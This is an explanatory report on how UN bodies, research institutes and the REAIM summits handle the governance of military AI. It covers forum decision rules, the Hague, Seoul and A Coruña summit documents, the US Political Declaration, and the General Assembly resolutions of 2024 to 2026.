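# The role of UN disarmament bodies and research institutes in governing military AI alongside the REAIM summits

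## Which institutions deal with military AI, and what can each decide?

Military AI is any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, from ordering spare parts to choosing targets. Governments discuss rules for it in the United Nations General Assembly in New York, in treaty talks on weapons in Geneva, and at the REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits, which a group of states runs outside the UN. Two UN bodies, the Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) and the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), support these discussions, as do research institutes outside the UN, such as SIPRI in Stockholm and CSET in Washington. These bodies organise meetings, draft reports, do research and train officials. Only states can make rules, and what they can decide varies considerably between forums.

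### What counts as military AI

UN texts use the term "AI in the military domain", though states have never agreed on a definition of AI. UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, an introduction for the public, roughly defines AI as systems that learn, solve problems, make predictions and take decisions at a level that seems to require human intelligence. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, defines it as any computational technique that lets machines solve complex problems that once only humans could solve. Both definitions cover very different kinds of machines.

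An army might buy AI for logistics, decision support or autonomous weapons. A logistics program might read maintenance records and predict which trucks will need new parts next month. An AI decision-support system analyses data, such as drone video and intercepted calls, and suggests targets or courses of action to a human commander, who then decides. Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action. One example is a drone that circles over an area and dives on whatever its software classifies as an enemy radar.

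A decision-support system, unlike an autonomous weapon, leaves a human to make a decision between the software's output and the attack. This distinction is less clear in practice than on paper, because a commander with a few seconds to check a suggestion may add very little to it. Robin Geiss, the director of UNIDIR, told reporters in October 2026 that it is "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control", according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026).

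States disagree about how to define an autonomous weapon, and the wording would determine which weapons a future agreement covers. UN texts often say "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), and Bruun and colleagues describe a long argument over the word "lethal". China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep it. Most other states wanted to drop it because lethality results from how a weapon is used, and because the word might exempt systems that injure people or destroy objects. States also disagree about the verb "identify". India, Japan and Singapore would count only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, to exclude guided missiles. New Zealand, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and others answer that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that the extra verb would narrow the talks too much.

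A complete ban on autonomous weapons would not cover most military AI, including software that proposes targets to a human. When the UN Secretary-General asked for views on the wider subject, states listed intelligence and surveillance, cyber defence, peacekeeping, logistics, training and threat detection among the uses they expected. States had discussed autonomous weapons for about a decade before the General Assembly first took up military AI as a whole, in 2024. In response to UN requests, 73 states sent views on autonomous weapons in 2024, and 31 sent views on other military AI in 2025. Bruun and colleagues infer from this difference that governments have thought less about the wider field, or at least have fewer settled positions on it.

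### What each forum can produce

A legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or a protocol attached to one, creates duties under international law for the states that join it. Resolutions, recommendations and declarations are non-binding. They record what governments think or intend, and a government that ignores one may face political consequences but does not break a treaty. Even without a new treaty, international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, limits how armies may use AI. It obliges attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. States in the Geneva talks agree that it applies to autonomous weapons but disagree about whether it is enough.

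The General Assembly has 193 members with one vote each. Under Articles 10 and 11 of the United Nations Charter, it may discuss disarmament and make recommendations on it, so a resolution on military AI cannot compel an army to do anything. The Assembly has more power inside the UN, where it can request a report from the Secretary-General, convene a meeting, or create a subsidiary organ such as an open-ended working group (OEWG), which every member state may join. The 2025 resolution on military AI used this power to set up three days of talks in Geneva and, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, assigned UNODA to summarise them.

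Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, a survey of the forums, states that a General Assembly resolution on military AI needs a simple majority. But Article 18 of the UN Charter requires two thirds of the members present and voting for recommendations on "the maintenance of international peace and security". The 2025 resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, so it met both thresholds.

States can adopt binding rules on particular weapons through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty. According to UNODA, the convention itself contains only general provisions, and the bans and restrictions are in five protocols. These cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Any party may propose another protocol. States adopted the one on blinding lasers in 1995, before anyone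 had used such a weapon, and supporters of rules on autonomous weapons would like to repeat that.

A protocol binds only the states that accept it. A state must accept at least two protocols to join the CCW and may add others later, according to UNODA's *Action to Promote the Universality of the Convention*. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* counted 128 parties to the convention in March 2025 but only 111 to the laser protocol. Indonesia, Iran, Kenya and North Korea were among the states that had not joined the convention. The CCW parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to study autonomous weapons. The group can draft elements of an agreement by consensus, but only the parties can decide to negotiate or adopt a protocol.

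The UN Disarmament Commission (UNDC) also includes every UN member. It discusses disarmament and adopts recommendations by consensus. These recommendations are harder to agree on than General Assembly resolutions, which don't require consensus, and are no more binding.

Each government at a REAIM summit decides whether to endorse the closing document, and a government that declines cannot stop others from endorsing it. The 2023 US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is also voluntary.

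| Forum | Members | Decision rule | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | All 193 UN members | Majority vote; two thirds for recommendations on peace and security | Resolutions: recommendations to states, instructions to the UN Secretariat |
| CCW | 128 parties (March 2025) | Consensus | Protocols, binding on the states that join each one |
| UNDC | All UN members | Consensus | Non-binding recommendations |
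| REAIM | No fixed membership; open to all states except Russia, and to companies, researchers and civil society | Each state endorses or declines | Non-binding summit documents |

The Security Council can bind all UN members, but so far it has only debated military AI. It held formal meetings on AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025. South Korea convened the last of these for an exchange of views, and no decision was expected. The UN handles civilian AI separately. In 2025, the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but their mandates do not cover military uses.

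### How a draft becomes a resolution

Resolutions on military AI pass through the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, which includes all member states. Each September the Assembly divides its agenda among its committees. After that, the First Committee holds a general debate and thematic discussions before acting on draft resolutions, according to the United Nations' *Report of the First Committee* (2025).

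One or more governments write a draft and submit it before a deadline. The provisional timetable for 2026 set that deadline for noon on 15 October and the voting for between 30 October and 6 November. Other governments can add their names as co-sponsors until the committee acts on the draft. An automatic United Nations transcript of one committee session shows the routine. The secretary identifies the draft and its sponsors and invites any remaining co-sponsors to press a button, and the chair announces a recorded vote. Delegations can also ask for separate votes on single paragraphs. If nobody asks for a vote, the committee can adopt the text without one.

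Adopting drafts without a recorded vote has become the exception in the UN General Assembly's First Committee. Of the 63 drafts that the committee adopted in 2025, 49 went to a recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

A draft that the committee approves is only a recommendation. The committee's rapporteur presents it to the full Assembly, where the same states vote again some weeks later. The count can change slightly between the two votes. A 2025 draft on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East won 171 votes in committee and 173 in the Assembly, with three against and three abstentions both times, according to *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* by the monitoring project Reaching Critical Will. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored that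 year's military AI text, draft L.46. Russia and the United States voted against it but could not block it, and the Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/58 on 1 December 2025, with 167 states in favour, 5 against and 5 abstaining.

### Why one state can block a consensus

Under a consensus rule, the chair declares a text adopted if no state objects. A state with doubts can stay silent and let the text pass, but one formal objection blocks it, however many others support it. Supporters know this in advance, so the rule affects the content of a text long before the final meeting.

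Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority at the CCW review conference of November 2026 backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028. In the closing hours, supporters gave up wording to win over Russia and the United States. They replaced "negotiate", which Russia would not accept, with "elaborate", and dropped a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". The parties agreed to elaborate "an instrument" without settling its legal status. Løvold writes for a newsletter that plainly favours a treaty, and some of the details from closed meetings are second-hand, but the outcome is not in doubt. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attribute the weak result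 to American and Russian opposition.

A state can object even earlier, over the agenda. According to Just Security, the United States opposed an item on emerging technologies at the UNDC in 2026, and the commission could then meet only informally, to discuss its working methods.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus, so a single state can block a proposed protocol. Blocking achieves more than declining to join, because it also denies the other parties a treaty within the CCW that they could use to judge states that stay out. Many governments defend the consensus rule as a guard against outcomes that would harm their national security. The rule also gives the states that build most of the weapons a reason to take part, and rules on weapons are less effective without them. Governments that lose patience can take a proposal to the General Assembly or negotiate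 outside the UN, as they did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008.

### The bodies around the talks

UNODA is a department of the UN Secretariat, based in New York and led by the High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, Izumi Nakamitsu. Member states fund it through the UN budget and through voluntary contributions for particular projects.

UNIDIR is an autonomous institute within the UN, based in Geneva, with its own statute. Geiss runs it, and a board of trustees approves its programme and budget. It is funded mainly by voluntary contributions, and in 2025 it had $12.5 million in revenue and 44 donors, according to the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026).

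REAIM is a series of summits with no permanent seat. They were held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026, and the next is due in Nairobi in April 2027 at Kenya's invitation. The host and its partner governments direct each summit and pay for it without UN money.

Sweden's parliament set up the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) as an independent foundation in 1966. Its director is Karim Haggag. The Swedish government gives SIPRI a yearly grant, and other governments and foundations pay for individual projects.

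The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a research centre within Georgetown University in Washington, with its own executive director. It opened in 2019 with a large grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy and relies mostly on philanthropic money.

A secretariat such as UNODA works for the member states collectively, servicing their meetings and writing the reports they request, which limits how far it can go in criticising any of them. An independent think tank chooses its own questions and can say that a government is wrong, but governments can ignore it, and it needs funders interested in its questions. UNIDIR has features of both, since it has a UN mandate and access to every delegation, while Article I of its statute protects its autonomy in research. The UN and think tanks are also not fully separate, as SIPRI's director sits on UNIDIR's board of trustees, alongside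 the heads of a Chinese arms control association and a Moscow research centre.

UNIDIR has lately come under some strain. Its 2025 grant from the regular UN budget was $786,500, about 6 per cent of its revenue that year. After a 20 per cent cut for 2026, the grant no longer covers even the salaries of the director and the executive officer. In September 2025 the Secretary-General proposed merging the institute into UNODA, promising to respect its research independence. The trustees have since endorsed a milder plan, under which the two bodies would first coordinate their planning and then move towards "a more integrated model" from 2028. UNIDIR's statute would remain in force.

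## What have the REAIM summits agreed, and why were they set up outside the UN?

Each of the three REAIM summits ended with a non-binding document on the responsible use of military AI. The documents have become more detailed, but support for them has fallen. When the Netherlands began the series in 2023, no UN forum covered military AI as a whole.

| Summit | Document | States attending | Endorsing states | United States | China |
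|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 15-16 February 2023 | Call to Action | 80 | 57 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, 9-10 September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | Over 90 | 61 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, 4-5 February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 85 | 35 at the close, 45 later | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

### Why the Netherlands began the series

The first summit carried out a Dutch parliamentary motion from April 2019, according to the Dutch government's letter to parliament, *Nederlandse inzet REAIM conferentie over verantwoorde AI in het militaire domein* (2023). At the time, governments discussed military AI mainly in the GGE, the Geneva group on autonomous weapons. The Netherlands wanted a broader discussion, and REAIM went beyond the GGE's mandate by also covering decision support, data analysis and cyber defence (Dutch government, 2023).

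The Netherlands also wanted companies and researchers to take part, because civilian firms develop most AI. Harjani (2026) notes in *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit* that the private sector is often left out of talks between governments.

A summit also avoided the consensus rule that slowed the GGE. By 2023 the group had agreed on 11 non-binding principles but had come little closer to a ban on autonomous weapons, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. Some states and campaigners therefore wanted to move the subject to another forum.

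The Dutch government did not, however, present REAIM as a way around the GGE. In a letter to parliament, it acknowledged the calls for another forum but preferred the CCW because all the relevant countries took part. It doubted that a treaty on autonomous weapons could work without the major military powers. After the first summit, it told parliament that REAIM offered no alternative platform for formal talks or decisions on those weapons. A Dutch diplomat, Robert in den Bosch, later chaired the GGE. The Netherlands used the summits to avoid a veto on the wider subject of military AI while continuing to work under the consensus rule on autonomous weapons.

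When the Dutch parliament asked why the summit had not committed countries to a ban on fully autonomous weapons, the government replied that it had chosen a broad and inclusive approach. It wanted to move the subject up the political agenda and improve understanding of it, which might eventually contribute to stronger regulation.

Just Security reports that the organisers did not invite Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine. The talks therefore left out a major military power at war, and Russia has since criticised the process as the work of a narrow group of countries.

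### The Hague, 2023

The first summit brought together about 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups, according to the Dutch government's *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). South Korea co-hosted the summit. The public programme included panels, an academic forum and a "Responsible Innovation Hub", where companies showed their products. On the second day, representatives of 80 states, many of them ministers, held a closed meeting.

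Dutch foreign minister Hoekstra announced the Call to Action at the end of the summit. Hoekstra (2023) said in the *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event* that "more than 60" states had endorsed it, while Just Security counted 57 a month later. The endorsers included the United States, China, France and the United Kingdom. China also recommended working through the UN, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*.

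India, Brazil and South Africa attended but did not endorse the document, and Austria did not endorse it either. Austria, Brazil and South Africa were among the states seeking a ban on autonomous weapons, and it was unclear whether they thought talks on "responsible" AI would help that effort or distract from it. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the commitments weak.

The REAIM (2023) Call to Action has 25 points, most of which recognise a problem or encourage discussion. Its endorsers promised to work to keep humans responsible and accountable for decisions made with AI. They also invited states to write national strategies, train personnel and share good practices. According to one point, a country that adopts military AI too slowly may fall behind militarily, while one that adopts it before enough testing may cause accidental harm. The document does not specify how much testing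 would be enough.

The Call to Action put military AI on the agenda of a large group of states, including the two leading AI powers. Such broad support was easier to win because the document required little of them.

### Seoul, 2024

South Korea hosted the second summit, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. More than 90 states took part in the ministerial meeting and 61 supported the Blueprint for Action, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) lists the United States, France, the United Kingdom, Japan, Pakistan and Ukraine among the supporters.

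China sent a delegation and joined the ministerial meeting. However, it was one of roughly 30 attending states that did not endorse the document, according to Lee in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*. China mainly objected to a passage on nuclear weapons, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. In that passage, the endorsers called it "especially crucial" to keep human control over all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons.

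The REAIM (2024) Blueprint for Action has 20 points and is more specific than the Call to Action. It lists the military uses of AI that may need the most attention: weapons, decision support in combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. Its endorsers agreed that responsibility can never pass to a machine, and that people should keep appropriate judgement and control over the use of force. They also wanted to stop AI from helping states or terrorists acquire weapons of mass destruction.

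Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described the change since the Hague summit as a move from shared understanding towards action. He also accepted that "we will never have the whole world on board". Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR called the Blueprint "an incremental step forward" and warned that moving too fast could put many countries off. The next summit partly supported his warning.

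### A Coruña, 2026

The organisers postponed the third summit from September 2025 to February 2026. It drew 1,200 participants, according to Ermert (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared with about 2,000 in The Hague. Representatives of 85 states attended.

According to press reports from the closing day, 35 countries endorsed the declaration. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, describes this as around a third of the countries present, though 35 out of 85 is 41 per cent. More governments joined afterwards. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), an analysis from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, gave a count of 40 on 26 February. The host's list, in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has 45.

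The 45 countries include Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Pakistan, Singapore, Kenya and Ukraine, but roughly two thirds are European. They also include Austria, which had stayed out in 2023. The United States, China, Russia, Israel, India and Brazil are not among them.

Five EU members are also missing: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. All five and Brazil co-sponsored the 2025 General Assembly resolution on military AI, according to Bruun and colleagues' list of sponsors, so these governments evidently do not oppose international talks on the subject. Delegates in A Coruña told Waldersee that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint texts. It is only a guess, but that might explain the absence of the five EU members, which are all on NATO's eastern flank and depend heavily on American protection.

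No government has officially explained its decision to endorse or not, according to Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026), so American and Chinese motives can only be inferred. The American decision fits a wider change of policy. A US military AI strategy published in January 2026 called for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism" and set "any lawful use" as the only limit on AI. The United States had also voted against the UN resolution on military AI a few months earlier. It still attended the A Coruña summit, but both it and China sent much smaller delegations than they had to Seoul, according to Horowitz and Kahn in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*.

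China's reasons are harder to identify. Its main objection in 2024 concerned nuclear weapons, but the 2026 document does not mention them and China still declined. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* cites a commentator named Jin, who argues that China found "responsible use" too vague and feared that the framework would entrench Western dominance in technology. The Chinese government has not confirmed this interpretation.

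The document's content may have discouraged other states. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text. Brekelmans described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want limits on military AI but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not.

Some observers instead blame competition from the General Assembly, which had begun its own work on military AI. RSIS calls this misleading because the Netherlands and South Korea, which founded REAIM, also sponsored the UN resolutions. Their sponsorship is good evidence that the two founders see the summits and the UN talks as complementary, but other governments with few diplomats to spare could still see less need for a summit document now that the UN covers the same subject.

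### What Pathways to Action asks of states

The REAIM Pathways to Action has 28 paragraphs, most of them recommendations for putting the earlier principles into practice.

Paragraphs 2 to 5 set out REAIM's place beside the UN. The endorsers call it a "State-led, multistakeholder initiative" for developing ideas that complement other work. They note the two General Assembly resolutions on military AI, the Secretary-General's 2025 report, the GGE, and the findings of GC REAIM, the expert commission that grew out of the first summit. They see REAIM as particularly useful for bringing together technical, industrial, military and legal expertise to test practical ideas. They do not propose that REAIM should negotiate rules. This modest description may be a response to the view, recorded in the Secretary-General's report, that initiatives outside the UN could fragment the discussion and undermine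 more inclusive efforts.

In paragraph 12, the endorsers agree that decision-support systems should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". How much human involvement is appropriate depends on the situation, what the system does, its technical limits, and human factors such as training and fatigue. The paragraph sets no minimum level of involvement, so a government could describe even a cursory check as judgement, and others would have little basis in the text for disputing it.

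Jeroen van der Vlugt, the chief information officer of the Dutch defence ministry, told the summit that regulations should define who is responsible at each stage, from a system's development to its use. He said the simpler rule that a human must always trigger the weapon is outdated and no longer holds even for conventional weapons. Much of Pathways to Action follows his approach. It calls for clear chains of command, records of how a system was built and used, and investigations after operations.

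Paragraphs 14 to 16 cover the checks before a system enters service:

- **Risk assessment.** States should consider assessing the legal, humanitarian and operational risks before they deploy a system, and update the assessment as conditions change.
- **Testing.** States should make testing part of their procurement rules and military doctrine, and tie each system to the uses for which they have tested it. Under this approach, software that recognises vehicles in open desert would need new tests before an army used it in a city.
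- **Legal review.** States should examine whether they could lawfully use AI-enabled weapons and methods of warfare. The paragraph refers to "applicable" obligations, so states that disagree about what the law requires can each follow their own interpretation.

These checks take time, but members of the opening panel at the same summit recommended shortening military procurement to keep up with AI. *Artificial Urgency* calls this shortsighted, because procurement is when armed forces verify that equipment works safely. The document leaves each government to decide how to balance speed against testing.

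Under paragraph 21, each government would name a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer, to coordinate between departments and deal with other countries. This is one of the easiest recommendations for outsiders to check, because they only need to find out whether a government has such an official.

Paragraph 23 proposes confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce the risk that one state misreads another's actions. States could share their policies and their methods for legal reviews, hold joint seminars and tabletop exercises, arrange visits to research centres, and consider lines of communication for a crisis. These measures are most useful between rivals, but few pairs of rivals have endorsed the document. Pakistan has endorsed it, but India, the United States, China and Russia have not.

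The recommendations have no deadlines, and endorsing states do not have to report on what they have done. Many paragraphs also contain qualifications such as "where appropriate" or "consistent with national security", so a government could endorse the document in good faith and change very little.

### What changed between 2024 and 2026

Pathways to Action is more practical than the Blueprint. In 2024, states encouraged "the development of effective legal review procedures", and in 2026 they called on one another to conduct the reviews. The Blueprint committed its endorsers to discuss testing further, while Pathways to Action explains where testing belongs in buying and using a system. The Blueprint mentioned confidence-building measures without describing any. Pathways to Action also adds the national focal point and a warning that AI could advance faster than the methods for checking it.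 The warning explicitly mentions artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses human abilities across most tasks.

Several important passages disappeared:

- the call for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons
- the call to prevent AI from spreading weapons of mass destruction
- the reference to human judgement and control over the use of force
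- the list of military uses needing particular attention
- the warning about an arms race

The use-of-force passage matters for autonomous weapons because the 2024 wording applied to any use of force with AI, while the closest equivalent in 2026, paragraph 12, applies only to decision support. Under other paragraphs, states and individuals are still accountable for what AI systems do, but a state can accept responsibility for a weapon without keeping control over each attack.

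RSIS finds the nuclear omission unsurprising, because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. All of them voted against or abstained on a 2025 General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear command systems. This reluctance helps explain why the summit did not take up GC REAIM's proposal for a legally binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, but not why the milder sentence from 2024 disappeared, since the United States, France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan had all accepted it. The drafters may have removed it in an unsuccessful attempt to win over China, but no public record confirms that motive.

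### The US-led Political Declaration

The United States used the summit in The Hague to launch its own initiative, the Political Declaration. It was more specific than the Call to Action, and neither document mentioned the other. The Declaration's first version had 12 guidelines, covering legal reviews, safeguards and appropriate human judgement, and required senior officials to oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems such as weapons. Participating states would also describe publicly how they were following the guidelines.

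The US State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* calls for military AI to be used within "a responsible human chain of command and control". Unlike the REAIM documents, it had one government in charge, which could recruit endorsers and organise meetings between them.

Support for the Declaration grew quickly. The US vice-president, Kamala Harris, announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed it, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The number soon reached 47, as Vergun reported for the US defence department in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. It stood at 54 in March 2024, according to a notice from the law firm Akin Gump, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible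 Military Use of AI* (2024). By then the Declaration had 10 measures.

The states endorsing the Declaration first met on 19 and 20 March 2024, at the invitation of the State Department. The meeting had 161 participants from 60 countries. They planned three working groups on assurance (evidence that a system works as intended), accountability and oversight, with Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States as chairs. The Declaration thus went further than REAIM, which has no working groups between summits.

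Work under the Declaration stopped in 2025, after the change of administration in Washington. It had depended on American staff and leadership, and no other government took over. The 2024 Blueprint listed the Declaration among the initiatives that states acknowledged, but Pathways to Action does not mention it.

REAIM has proved more durable, partly because several governments share the work of running it. Horowitz and CSET's Kahn suggest that it could take over some of the training and advice that the Declaration once provided to other governments. They argue that the middle powers behind REAIM should continue regardless of how far the United States and China take part. This would keep willing states cooperating, but it would do little to restrain the countries with the most advanced military AI.

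### The fourth summit, in Nairobi

The third summit ended without a host for the next one, and some observers expected it to be the last. On 19 June 2026, Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, announced that Nairobi would host a fourth, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenya named first African host of global military AI Summit in 2027* (2026). He made the announcement at a UNIDIR conference in Geneva, just after the UN's informal exchanges on military AI. The summit will take place on 7 and 8 April 2027.

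Kenya co-hosted the Seoul summit and convened the African consultations before the second and third summits. According to CIO Africa's *Kenya To Host Global Military AI Summit In 2027*, Thigo said the Nairobi meeting would focus on putting responsible AI into practice through training, stronger institutions and cooperation with industry. African governments have so far had a small part in the results, with only Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal on the Spanish list of endorsers.

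Kenya also has to decide whether to seek a fourth document. Harjani advises against making a new document the main aim and proposes three alternatives. Working groups could write guidelines on specific problems, as the Political Declaration's groups were meant to do. A permanent forum could keep companies involved between summits, or the regional consultations could provide more training. All three would need staff and money throughout the year. REAIM has no secretariat of its own, so it would have to get both from its member governments or from partners such as UNIDIR.

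## What has the UN General Assembly decided about military AI?

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI as a whole in December 2024 and a second in December 2025. A third passed the First Committee in October 2026. The Netherlands and South Korea led all three. In these texts the Assembly has affirmed some general principles and decided, step by step, how governments should continue the discussion.

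| | Resolution 79/239 (2024) | Resolution 80/58 (2025) | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main decision | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views | Three days of informal exchanges in Geneva | A "structured dialogue" |
| First Committee | 6 November 2024: 165 for, 2 against, 6 abstaining | 6 November 2025: 163 for, 5 against, 5 abstaining | 30 October 2026: 171 for |
| Full Assembly | Adopted 24 December 2024 | 1 December 2025: 167 for, 5 against, 5 abstaining | No result confirmed by 5 December 2026 |

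Published accounts often confuse the committee vote with the Assembly vote, or get the dates wrong. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) dates the second resolution to 5 December 2025, and Just Security places the American vote against it in October. The table's 2025 dates and vote counts come from UN records.

### The 2024 resolution

A month after the Seoul summit, a Dutch representative told the First Committee that it was time to bring military AI to the UN, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *UNGA 1C*. South Korea's delegate said the two sponsors wanted to bring many countries into the discussion. The Assembly offered a much larger audience than the Seoul summit, where 61 states had endorsed the closing document.

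More than 60 delegations co-sponsored the draft. The monitoring service Digital Policy Alert dates the committee's vote to 6 November 2024. Only North Korea and Russia voted against, and Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The United States voted in favour.

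A UN resolution has a preamble, which gives background and reasons, and numbered operative paragraphs, which contain what the Assembly affirms, encourages, requests or decides. In the first operative paragraph of the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), states affirmed that international law, including the UN Charter, international humanitarian law and human rights law, applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. The preamble lists the stages of that life cycle, from "pre-design" through testing, sale, procurement and use to decommissioning. The principle therefore applies to the engineers who design a system and the ministry that buys it, as well as to its use on the battlefield.

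In the same paragraph, international law applies "to matters governed by it". This qualification does not settle which branch of law governs a particular activity, such as collecting data to train a targeting system. Governments that disagree on this could all accept the sentence.

The Assembly also borrowed the summits' vocabulary, although the resolution does not name REAIM. It described responsible military AI as "human-centric, accountable, safe, secure and trustworthy" and used in compliance with international law. The preamble mentions possible benefits, including better protection of civilians. It also lists dangers: an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for starting a conflict, escalation, the spread of the technology to armed groups, and biased data that could harm people because of their gender, race or age.

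Most of the operative paragraphs encourage governments to take voluntary steps, such as assessing the effects of military AI and sharing knowledge with developing countries. The Assembly gave the one substantial task to the Secretary-General, asking him to collect views from states, international organisations, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), civil society, scientists and industry, and to report on them in 2025. The request focused on "areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems" because the GGE in Geneva already dealt with those weapons.

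The resolution excludes civilian AI and does not define AI. It contains no ban, deadline or plan to negotiate a treaty. Human control appears only in the preamble, where states are "mindful" of the need for safeguards, including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force. The resolution does not mention nuclear weapons, although the Seoul Blueprint had addressed them three months earlier. Leaving them out may have made the text easier for nuclear-armed states to accept. China, which had declined to endorse the Blueprint mainly because of its nuclear passage, neither opposed the resolution nor abstained.

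### The 2025 resolution

In its second resolution, the Assembly repeated the general principles and decided to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, where states would discuss the Secretary-General's report, proposals for rules, and next steps. According to UNODA, the talks were open to the "full participation" of all member and observer states, international and regional organisations, the ICRC, academia, civil society and industry. The participants had no mandate to adopt anything, and UNODA would write a factual summary for the First Committee.

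The sponsors defended this as a deliberately small step. According to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), the Dutch delegate told the committee that some states were ready to move quickly while others were still working out a national approach. The sponsors did "not presume a fixed endpoint" and wanted states to define one together.

The Secretariat estimated that the meeting would cost just $77,600: $65,700 for interpretation and documents, $9,500 for the travel of two UNODA officials, and $2,400 for sound and recording. But it warned the committee that it could carry out the mandate only if it had enough cash.

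Burundi, Israel and the United States now joined North Korea and Russia in voting against. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained in the final vote. The American vote was the most important change since 2024, as Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* noted. The United States told the committee that it would reject any UN effort to assert control over AI.

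The committee also voted separately on 14 paragraphs and kept every one. Five of these votes show where the disagreements lay:

| Subject of the paragraph | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| International law, including human rights law, applies (operative paragraph 1) | 144 | 1 | 12 |
| The idea of responsible use (preamble, paragraph 3) | 148 | 2 | 7 |
| Exchanges held elsewhere, including in smaller groups (preamble, paragraph 15) | 146 | 0 | 10 |
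| Holding the informal exchanges (operative paragraph 9) | 148 | 3 | 6 |
| Their length and participants (operative paragraph 10) | 143 | 4 | 7 |

The paragraphs received fewer votes in favour than the 163 for the whole resolution, mainly because fewer delegations took part. Between 154 and 158 voted on each paragraph, compared with 173 on the resolution. The abstentions are more informative, especially the 12 on the international law paragraph, the most for any paragraph.

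India was among those 12, although it voted for the resolution as a whole. It said that only humanitarian law governs armed conflict. In *India’s Explanations of Vote* (2025), its Permanent Mission to the UN rejected any human rights obligations in armed conflict and added that the First Committee was the wrong place to discuss them. Iran, which abstained on the resolution, went further and said it was premature to claim that even humanitarian law fully applies to AI.

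Mexico also voted in favour, but it objected to the word "responsible". Its delegate said that states had never agreed what responsible use meant and that the sponsors were defining it for them in advance. Mexico saw a clear imbalance in the discussion between countries that already use military AI and those that do not, and was concerned about resistance to clear references to human control. Egypt had similar criticisms, although it belongs to the core group of states that supports the two sponsors. It wanted the text to define human judgement and control, and to prioritise the risks of military AI over the opportunities.

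The large majority therefore included governments that thought the text went too far and others that thought it did not go far enough. They could agree on three days of talks because these committed them to so little. A stricter resolution would have had to settle some of these disputes and would probably have lost votes from one group or the other.

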